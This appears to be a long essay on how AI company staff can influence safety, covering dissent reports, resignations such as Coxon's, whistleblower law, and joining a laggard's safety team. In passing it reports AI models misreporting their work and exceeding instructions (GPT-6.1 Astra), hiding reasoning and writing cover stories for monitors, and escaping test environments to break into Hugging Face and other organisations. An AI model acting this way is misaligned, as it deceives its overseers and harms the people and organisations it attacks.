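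The people who ran the tests are a tiny part of OpenAI, and there is no sign that they threatened anything, but they could withhold a passing result. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, announced that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and OpenAI never released it, although the release had already been scheduled. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the tests delayed OpenAI's next release by only weeks.

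OpenAI also gave up fairly little by conceding. It had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so it already had a strong new product on sale. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers would have complained. It's unclear whether OpenAI's leaders would have accepted the same verdict on a model that was safe for customers and dangerous only in the long run, or on one the company needed to catch up with a competitor.

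On the day the news broke, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes extending this kind of authority from releases to training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risky activity is acceptably safe. Regulators expect this sort of argument in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wants this kind of documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) can continue.

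卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines, describes how objections would work. Someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

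A researcher who joins OpenAI as an ordinary member of the safety staff can write a dissent, but only senior leaders can veto. Those leaders are executives, and other executives can replace them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was later updated with OpenAI's denial, which says that the research leads for those risks all report to Jain. In either account, managers decide how to organise the people who run the tests.

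Managers also decide how safe it is to object, and a dissent report is of little use if its author expects to be fired for being frank. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote to its oversight bodies, arguing that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outside safety organisations. They deny leaking to the press and say that OpenAI had treated the conduct in question as normal a month earlier. Their letter gives only one side of the dispute.

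Staff asked for protection from this sort of retaliation in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a joint letter. The Hill reports that six of them withheld their names. The signers wanted companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to support open criticism. OpenAI had begun to release former staff from such contracts a few weeks earlier, after press reports, so the letter didn't cause that change. Meta was still enforcing such a contract in 2026.

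### Doubts about the strongest models

By late 2026 some staff objected to releasing the most powerful models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring it.

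Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources can't show how many of several thousand employees share these doubts, and journalists tend to hear from worried employees. The insiders also don't yet agree on what to demand. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, others would keep the best models for internal use, and others would stop training new ones. Managers can't concede to all of these groups, and anonymous sources can't credibly promise to stay in return for concessions.

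Keeping models inside the company is the easiest of these positions for managers to accept, but it may achieve the least. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The models that broke into Hugging Face were in testing, not on sale. A company that stopped releasing its best models could still use them to build better ones, and fewer outsiders would be able to see what the models do. Staff who want to reduce this risk might do better to ask for limits on training and internal use, which OpenAI's proposed safety cases at least address.

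### What the successful cases share

Researchers have studied technology-worker activism but haven't produced a success rate like the ones that exist for investors. Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns and attributed their successes to a shared culture and high demand for scarce AI talent. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan examined a decade of protests to understand how workers report harms and why they claim a say in the response. Both works help explain what staff do, but the researcher with three job offers can't use them to estimate how likely a future protest is to succeed.

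The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Staff involved | What they could withhold | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000, about 5% of Google | Skilled work and good publicity | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out AI weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI letter, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 | Almost all of the company's work | Altman returned within days and stayed |
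| Microsoft protests, 2025 | An organised minority | Little beyond good publicity | Microsoft fired protesters and later cut some services to one Israeli unit |
| Google and OpenAI letter on military AI, 2026 | Hundreds | Nothing stated | OpenAI signed a military deal and then tightened its terms |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Between 1,100 and just over 1,300 | Nothing stated | Executives backed the request, which only governments can grant |
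| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety testers | A passing test result | OpenAI cancelled the release, and a successor came out in November |

In the three clearest successes, at Google in 2018 and at OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, staff demanded a specific decision that managers could make immediately and anyone could check. Refusing would also have harmed the company more than agreeing. The number of people involved mattered less than what they controlled. The few people testing GPT-6.1 Astra had more effect on a release than the hundreds who signed the letter on military AI had on a contract, because OpenAI had made the test results part of its release decision.

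Staff also did better when someone else was pushing the same way. Investors wanted Altman back, the press was following Project Maven, and customers would have disliked a model that misreported its work. In a smaller case, both staff and investors objected to an erotic mode for ChatGPT before OpenAI put it on hold, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Shelves Erotic ChatGPT Mode Indefinitely*. OpenAI was also cutting other products that week. Having allies makes success more likely, but it also makes it harder to tell what the staff contributed.

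Single decisions have lasted better than general promises. Google never returned to the original Maven contract, but it dropped its weapons pledge once circumstances changed. An employee who could win either a decision about the next model or a principle for all future models should probably choose the decision, unless an outside body can enforce the principle.

These patterns come from a handful of public cases, which are unlikely to be typical because staff usually write an open letter only after a private request has failed. Suppose staff make 100 private requests and managers grant 60. Of the 40 they refuse, five lead to open letters, and one of those letters succeeds. An outsider sees a success rate of 20%, but staff got what they wanted 61% of the time. If managers had granted only five of the private requests, and staff had written open letters about five of the others and dropped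 the rest, one successful letter would still give a visible success rate of 20%, but the true rate would be 6%.

The investor studies avoided part of this problem because one asset manager kept a record of all its attempts, including the failures. No AI company has published a similar record of its own staff's attempts. OpenAI's dissent reports could become the first if the company let outsiders count how often a written objection changed or stopped a training run.

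## What public resignations achieve

An employee who resigns over safety can affect a company in three ways. The company loses that person's work, at least until it finds a replacement. The resignation can also lead outsiders to conclude that something is wrong. And the person can then criticise the company without risking their job.

These effects don't always occur together. A researcher who moves quietly to a university deprives the company of their work but tells outsiders nothing. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, as Lichtenberg notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many* (2026). Google had plenty of other researchers, so most of the effect came from what Hinton said afterwards.

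A large company can usually replace one person, so a lone resignation has to work mainly through other people, such as legislators, journalists, recruits and the colleagues who stay.

### Why people believe a costly exit

Resigning can mean giving up a salary, unvested shares and access to the strongest models, while saying that a company is careless takes little sacrifice. Someone who didn't believe their own warning would have little reason to give up so much, so a resignation that involves such losses is good evidence that the person is sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

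Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is careless. The outsider has followed one researcher there for years, and thinks the chance of that researcher resigning in protest is 1 in 500 if the company is careless and 1 in 5,000 if it is careful. If the researcher resigns in protest, the outsider should now put the chance of carelessness at about 71%.

But outsiders rarely choose in advance which researcher to watch. If the company has 5,000 employees like this one, there is a 63% chance that at least one will resign in protest if the company is careful, and somebody almost certainly will if it is careless. An outsider who hears only that somebody has resigned should therefore raise their estimate that the company is careless from 20% to just 28%. They would learn much more from knowing how many people have left and whether their former colleagues agree with them.

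The effect of a public resignation also depends on who leaves. Safety researchers know most about the risks, but a sceptic can dismiss their warnings by saying that worried people choose that job. It is harder to dismiss someone who builds models in this way, although they may know less about how to control those models.

A resignation from a company that leads on safety is ambiguous. It could mean that even the most careful company is taking unacceptable risks, or only that careful companies hire people who are easily alarmed. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, thinks a sense of doom attracts talent to Anthropic and sometimes drives it away. A less careful company with two or three safety staff will have few safety resignations however badly it behaves, so a lack of protest there is not reassuring.

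### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a self-improving system would do the research to make itself more capable.

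*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to get there first because they expected every rival to be less responsible. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, also quotes his claims that executives tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

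He almost certainly posted on Tuesday 8 September, though reports disagree about the date. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, gives Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives late Tuesday. paddo specifies the evening of 8 September, Pacific time. Nolan gives Monday (7 September), while Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, give 9 September. The time difference may explain the later date, since it was already 9 September in Europe when he posted.

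Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Newton puts Anthropic's value at the time at $965 billion, so Coxon may have given up a lot of money. He still held shares in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in a rival, but his posts criticised OpenAI as well.

He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His posts predicted what the race would lead to and made a claim about what people at AI companies already believed, rather than exposing misconduct at Anthropic.

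Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed his account of what people there believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

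Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. Nolan notes that it is close to the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers about the chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. But Hubinger and Marks described a danger from their own employer's product while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That makes their statements harder to dismiss than those of a former employee with a grievance.

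Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's warnings from inside Anthropic strengthened each other. Hubinger had given similar warnings for years to little notice, but his reply to Coxon drew 41 million views, according to Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic. The resignation gave Hubinger an audience, and Hubinger, who was still at the company, confirmed what Coxon could only assert after leaving. If everyone at Anthropic with these worries had already left, nobody senior would have been there to confirm Coxon's claims.

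### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's first post had 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios, and 169 million by 13 September, according to paddo. Huamani writes that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but the other reports count views, and one person can view a post several times. Earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's May 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 announcement that he was leaving Anthropic drew about 1 million.

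All three gave similar warnings, so the warnings can't explain the difference. One rival explanation is that the public had just seen AI systems behave dangerously. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models compromised at least three organisations after escaping from their test environments. AI's abilities were also in the news. On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

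Lichtenberg points to a different change in public opinion. Several pollsters found that majorities of Americans turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, largely after the earlier resignations and before Coxon's. People who already resented the AI industry over electricity bills may have been more willing to believe it was dangerous.

Publicity helped too. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, according to paddo. The same day, Joe Rogan released a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks that Coxon arranged press coverage, as people with an announcement usually do, but that nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

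Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see others adopting it, and a trivial early advantage can decide which of several similar messages spreads widely. Because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, the number of views is almost no evidence of whether Coxon was right. The next person to resign also shouldn't expect an audience of the same size.

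### What followed in public opinion and politics

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged after the post, and that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. It is less clear whether anyone changed their mind, because the polls taken before and after 8 September asked different questions. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In a poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would. The wording alone could explain the ten-point difference, since people can see a moderate risk of something they think is unlikely.

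YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare concern over time, but over three years. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. One week in September can't explain a three-year change, and the split suggests that party politics had a lot to do with it.

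*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that by the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Hashim and colleagues cite polling in which AI ranked only 22nd among the issues voters cared about most. A politician could therefore share the public's concern and still put off acting on it.

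Politicians responded quickly, mostly with statements. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Two other developments that month are weaker evidence of Coxon's influence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned, and Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, reported two days after he resigned, was about the Hugging Face attack. President Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

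Anthropic first responded by telling CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, whereas Amodei's essay ruled out halting training. Sam Altman, who backed the essay, said that pacing did not mean "stopping".

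The resignation may have made it easier for the executives to say this, or made them say it sooner, but it probably didn't change what they believed. Seven months before Coxon resigned, Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Amodei had said at Davos that AI was advancing too fast. His September essay also gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for every frontier company to slow down.

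### Earlier departures

OpenAI lost far more staff in 2024 than Anthropic did in September 2026. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April. Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May. They led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team. Kokotajlo estimated that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

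OpenAI set up a new safety and security committee in May and added Zico Kolter, an AI security researcher, to its board in August. The resignations may have encouraged both moves, but Kokotajlo thought the company was further marginalizing the people most concerned with long-term safety. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". They had made no joint demand that OpenAI could have met to keep them.

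Sharma's resignation in February 2026 is the closest comparison with Coxon's, because both men left Anthropic and warned of catastrophe. Sharma worked on safeguards and wrote that his team faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left OpenAI in the same week. Newton recalls only "a minor stir" over Sharma, who planned to study poetry. The contrast with the response to Coxon suggests that the events of the summer and the replies from colleagues mattered more than which company Coxon had left.

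By the time David Robinson resigned in October 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies had called for slower development themselves. After that, departing employees had to raise a more specific concern than fear of the technology if they were to tell outsiders anything new.

Most people who leave AI companies over safety seem to do so without protesting publicly. They have often found the company an unpleasant place to work and think their research would go better elsewhere. Counting public resignations therefore understates how many people have left over safety. Public resignations also give a poor idea of why people typically leave, because those who leave in protest have more reason to explain themselves.

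Protest is unusual in government too. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970. Fewer than one in ten protested publicly as they left, and those who did rarely returned to high office. British ministers resigned in protest much more often. Weisband and Franck argued that this was partly because a British minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, and with it a salary, a platform and a chance of promotion later, whereas an American cabinet member usually has no seat in Congress to return to. Anthony Eden, for example, resigned as foreign secretary in 1938, rejoined the government the following year and eventually became prime minister.

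A well-known AI researcher, who can easily find another job, is closer to the British minister. This makes public protest easier, but it also makes resigning weaker evidence of conviction, because the researcher gives up less. A junior researcher who can't easily move is closer to the American official, and would take a bigger risk by speaking out.

### What former employees can say

People who leave a company can speak only as freely as their contracts allow. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

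Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days of the report, the company began telling former staff that it would not enforce the terms. Until then, an outsider couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed the terms. Meta still uses a non-disparagement agreement, so a lack of criticism from its former staff is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

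Former employees must still keep trade secrets even if a company ends its non-disparagement terms. They may be free to call the company reckless but unable to publish the test results that would prove it. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left six months ago may never have seen the company's newest models.

In June 2024, employees of several AI companies signed a joint letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it focuses on illegal conduct and much of what worried them was legal.

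California has since filled part of that gap. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

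The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It applies to reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to posts on social media. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report violations of the law. Since August 2026, the European Union has given whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide.

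An employee with evidence of a specific danger usually has better legal protection if they take it to a regulator before going public. Someone who mainly wants to say that the whole industry is moving too fast has much less protection, and may find it safer to resign before speaking out.

### Staying in order to raise the alarm later

Some people stay at an AI company so they can warn the world if something goes badly wrong. For this to work, they need to find out about the danger, still be able and willing to report it, and have evidence clear enough to convince outsiders.

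Suppose an employee stays at an AI company so that they can raise the alarm about a serious danger. They have a 40% chance of finding out about one. If they do, there is a 70% chance that they can still report it, and then a 50% chance that their evidence is clear enough. The chance of a convincing alarm is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 14%. If such an alarm has a 50% chance of changing what the company does, staying has a 7% chance of success. A public resignation today with a 5% chance of success would be slightly worse, but the two would be equal if the chance of still being able to report fell from 70% to 50%. These figures are invented to illustrate how three moderate doubts can together make a convincing alarm unlikely.

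Employees who hope to reveal a hidden danger may not have access to the information they need. Companies can keep their most sensitive information to a few senior people, and have more reason to do so as the stakes rise. Coxon didn't need secret information, because he was reporting what his colleagues believed. Employees who do need it can sometimes get it without a senior title. For example, the people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra were among the first to learn that it misreported its work. The choice of team therefore matters a lot for an employee who plans to reveal such a danger.

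Another doubt is that an employee who discloses confidential evidence may get only one chance. Even where the law stops a company from firing that person, managers can move them away from sensitive work. Knowing this, an employee may keep waiting for a better moment until it is too late. Employees seem able to give general warnings more than once. Hubinger had been giving them since at least 2022 and still led his team in September 2026. Kokotajlo has continued to give them since he left, including in a letter to the sponsor of a California AI bill in August 2024.

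Finally, the evidence may never be clear enough, because danger may build up gradually and what seems obvious to a researcher may mean little to a legislator. Staff don't always need clear evidence to be heard. Coxon got enormous attention without any evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. But that general warning mostly produced broad statements, and clear evidence seems to matter more for getting a company to do something specific, as the Guardian's evidence did at Microsoft.

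An employee who decides to wait could write down in advance what would make them resign publicly, such as the release of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Otherwise, each incident may seem only slightly worse than the last, and never bad enough to justify a step they can take only once.

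## The case for working at a laggard

At a leader, the researcher with three job offers would have good colleagues and plenty of useful work. The argument for choosing the laggard instead is that other people will do most of the leader's useful work anyway, while at the laggard hardly anyone will. It has four premises:

1. The laggard's models will matter.
2. The laggard has few safety staff.
3. The first few people on a safety team add more than later ones.
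4. A newcomer can get something done there.

The argument depends on all four premises, since a tiny safety team is an opportunity only if one more member could change what the company does. The second premise is the easiest to accept, at least for xAI, whose safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Whether the laggard's models will matter

A careless company can do a lot of harm without having the best model. In December 2025 xAI built the image-editing tools of its chatbot, Grok, into the social network X, which let anyone with an account alter photographs of real people. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, that Grok then made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The largest AI companies had typically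 put strict limits on this kind of editing.

The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how capable the system is. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) says a careless company would matter a great deal if it had the most capable models, or if it were one of several companies with similarly powerful models. Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit Redwood Research, thinks the first situation is quite plausible. He also thinks that if many companies have powerful models at once, some of them will very probably be careless.

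If the careless company is ahead, he thinks its more responsible rivals should do safety research that it can adopt. If it is one of several equals, he thinks its safety staff should concentrate on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe, because people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone. A researcher who mainly wants to publish would therefore have little reason to join a laggard that is level with its rivals.

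A laggard may also fall behind, in which case safety work there would prevent less harm. Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* links the departures partly to frustration that Grok hadn't caught up. The first premise is a forecast about a particular company that could easily become false while the researcher works there.

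### How quickly the gains fall off

The first people on a safety team can take on the most urgent neglected tasks, leaving less urgent ones for later recruits. Nobody has measured how quickly the gains from adding people fall, but a logarithmic curve illustrates the effect. Suppose a team of n people has a total effect of ln(1 + n). Growing from 3 people to 4 at the laggard adds ln(5/4), or 0.223, while growing from 200 to 201 at the leader adds ln(202/201), or 0.005. On this curve, one more person adds about 45 times as much to the small team, so the researcher should choose the laggard unless they would be less than about 2% as effective there as at the leader.

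That 2% depends heavily on the choice of curve. A logarithmic curve implies that 200 people achieve less than four times as much as three people do, which seems too pessimistic about large teams. The table compares the logarithmic curve with two others.

| Curve | Effect of 200 people compared with 3 | Value of one more person on the small team compared with the large one | Effectiveness the researcher needs at the laggard |
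|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 3.8 times | 45 times | 2% |
| Square root | 8.2 times | 7.6 times | 13% |
| Straight line | 67 times | Equal | 100% |

The case for the laggard also depends on the size of the leader's safety team. Under a strict definition of safety work, some leaders have only a few dozen safety staff. Even on the logarithmic curve, one more person adds only seven times as much to a team of 3 as to a team of 30, so the researcher would have to be at least 14% as effective at the laggard as at the leader to contribute as much there.

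"Effectiveness" here must include how much the company's models matter. Suppose the laggard's models are a fifth as important as the leader's, and the researcher would get a fifth as much done there. Their effectiveness is 4%, which is enough on the logarithmic curve with a leader's team of 200 but far too little on the square-root curve. The third premise is probably true across a wide range of team sizes, although a team might need a minimum number of people to achieve anything. But the premise doesn't settle the choice unless we know roughly how much a newcomer could do.

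### Why researchers may cluster at one company

If early hires add so much more than later ones, safety researchers should spread out across companies. Mark Xu's *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024) argues that they don't spread out enough. Xu, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, compared Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which he thought might build the smartest models because it had plenty of talent and owned its computers. Anthropic rented its computers and could run into trouble if its suppliers became competitors.

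Xu had nevertheless heard that many safety researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind. He suspected that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, which would attract people even if they could be more useful elsewhere. Google DeepMind had also recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, so researchers living there no longer had to rule it out because of location.

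People replying to Xu pointed out that strong researchers may improve one another's work, so concentrating them could be worthwhile. One guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher more computing power and thought Google DeepMind would be harder to influence because it was larger and more bureaucratic. Xu accepted that internal politics might make research there less productive. He thought this mattered most if a researcher's impact came mainly from their own research, which he considered possible but not that plausible.

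Xu admitted that he had no first-hand evidence of researchers overlooking Google DeepMind. Anthropic has also reached the frontier while renting computers. Moreover, Xu was comparing two companies with relatively good safety practice. His point about comfort applies more strongly to a real laggard, where safety work is likely to be less pleasant and far fewer people do it. But some of that unpleasantness comes from managers who resist safety work, and they would resist a newcomer's work too. A shortage of safety staff may therefore be a sign that the fourth premise is false.

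### What happens when investors punish the worst polluters

Investors who care about the climate often move money from the dirtiest companies to the cleanest. Hartzmark and Shue argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2026) that this can make the dirty companies dirtier. They measured impact elasticity, how much a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes.

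Hartzmark and Shue ranked American listed companies by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue, using data from 2002 to 2020, and called the highest-emitting fifth brown and the lowest-emitting fifth green. Powell (2026), in *Does ESG divestment cut emissions?*, reports that in the 2026 version of their study the average brown company emitted 257 times as much per dollar as the average green one. Green companies are mostly insurers, banks and healthcare firms, which have very little left to cut. If the insurer Travelers had eliminated all its emissions in 2021, the reduction would have equalled a cut of less than 1% at Martin Marietta, which makes heavy building materials.

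When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, brown companies emitted 6.2 more tonnes per $1 million of sales, while green companies showed no statistically significant change. Hartzmark and Shue explain this with a model in which a project's value today is next year's payment divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the payment's yearly growth rate.

Suppose a cement maker can choose between two projects. The dirty one pays $5 million next year, growing by 2% a year, while the clean one pays $3 million, growing by 4%. At a cost of capital of 7%, both are worth $100 million. At 8%, the dirty project is worth about $83 million and the clean one $75 million, so the manager chooses the dirty one. A higher cost of capital makes early profits more attractive, and cleaner production usually costs a lot upfront and saves money later.

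A link between emissions and the cost of capital doesn't show which causes the other, because cutting emissions might itself make it cheaper for a company to raise money. Hartzmark and Shue therefore looked for changes in the cost of capital that a company's own emissions were unlikely to have caused. One test used the share returns of other companies in the same industry. Another, in the 2026 version of the paper, used long-term debt that happened to fall due during the 2007 credit crisis, when refinancing was expensive.

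A third test, in the October 2024 version by Hartzmark and Shue, used changes in investors' demand for dividends. When demand is high, capital becomes cheaper for companies with high payouts, even if their business hasn't improved. In those years, brown companies with high payouts cut their emissions by 43 tonnes more per $1 million of revenue than other brown companies did. The same version found that brown companies in financial distress increased their emissions by roughly 40 to 75 tonnes per $1 million. Because such different tests agree, it is fairly likely that costlier capital raises emissions per dollar at brown companies.

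The effect of ordinary divestment would still be small. Powell describes a calculation with two imaginary companies, one brown and one green, that each sell $35 billion of goods a year. A gap of one percentage point between their costs of capital raises their total emissions by 83,720 tonnes if they are in different industries. If they compete in the same industry, emissions fall by 18,326 tonnes, because customers can switch to the cleaner supplier. Together the companies emit about 46 million tonnes, so both changes are below 0.2%. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment changes the cost of capital by less than 1/200 of the gap in this example.

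Hartzmark and Shue also measured emissions per dollar of revenue. A company that shrinks enough will emit less in total even if it emits more per dollar. They don't claim that divestment is counterproductive overall.

Pressure can work differently when it depends on how a company behaves. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) found that some of the largest energy companies had begun to use a lower cost of capital when assessing their greener divisions. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) studied a 1996 American law that made lenders less liable for cleaning up their borrowers' pollution. Borrowers then polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%, which suggests that lenders had been restraining them.

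This research lends some support to the idea that a safety researcher should go where there is most harm to reduce, but the comparison is flawed in several ways. No frontier AI company resembles an insurer with almost nothing to clean up. A company that leads on safety with a C+ is still building some of the most powerful systems, so one more researcher there could have a great deal of harm to reduce.

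The reasons for bad conduct may differ too. A brown company may lack the money for cleaner equipment, whereas Meta has offered individual researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A rich laggard with a tiny safety team has probably chosen not to pay for a larger one, so a researcher can't assume it will improve because someone offers to help. No study has measured how a laggard's conduct changes when safety staff join.

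The parallel also leaves out that safety staff can restrain a company. If managers listen to them, this is a more direct reason to join a laggard than anything in the investor data.

### Ten people at a careless company

Shlegeris imagined what roughly ten deeply worried employees could do at a company that pays lip service to AI risk but takes little interest in the danger that its own models might work against it. They have little political influence, but the company, like many start-ups, lets people carry out their own ideas. They aim to make it easier for managers to leave them alone than to fire them.

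Safety-minded staff at a laggard could collect evidence of danger to persuade others, implement safety measures, or research how to make future models trustworthy. Their work must be cheap and must not make other people's work noticeably harder, or the company will undo it. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk under these conditions. He usually advises unhappy safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them, although it depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where he thinks one more person would contribute much less to implementing safety measures because many others would do that work.

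The replies questioned how much computing power the group would control. Shlegeris sometimes pictures it having 3% of the company's total. An equal split would give ten people in a company of 1,000 researchers 1%. The person who had persuaded him to use a higher figure argued that the group could justify some projects on other grounds, such as improving the company's own forecasts. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested 0.3%, reasoning that safety work would need less computing power than building models and that managers would value it less than the other researchers' work.

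If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, shares of 3%, 1% and 0.3% would be worth $300 million, $100 million and $30 million. Shah thought a group could do useful work even with 0.3%. Another commenter doubted that a company in a rush would give 3% to a subject it didn't care about, citing OpenAI's broken promise of computing power for its superalignment team.

Shah's main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" the group could do without making someone else's work harder. Large companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even finding out how a system works means interrupting the person who built it, who has their own deadlines. Shah thought of one exception, checking the company's own use of its models after the fact, which he thought would cause only a little extra work. He also said that a company with a very free culture might change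 his mind.

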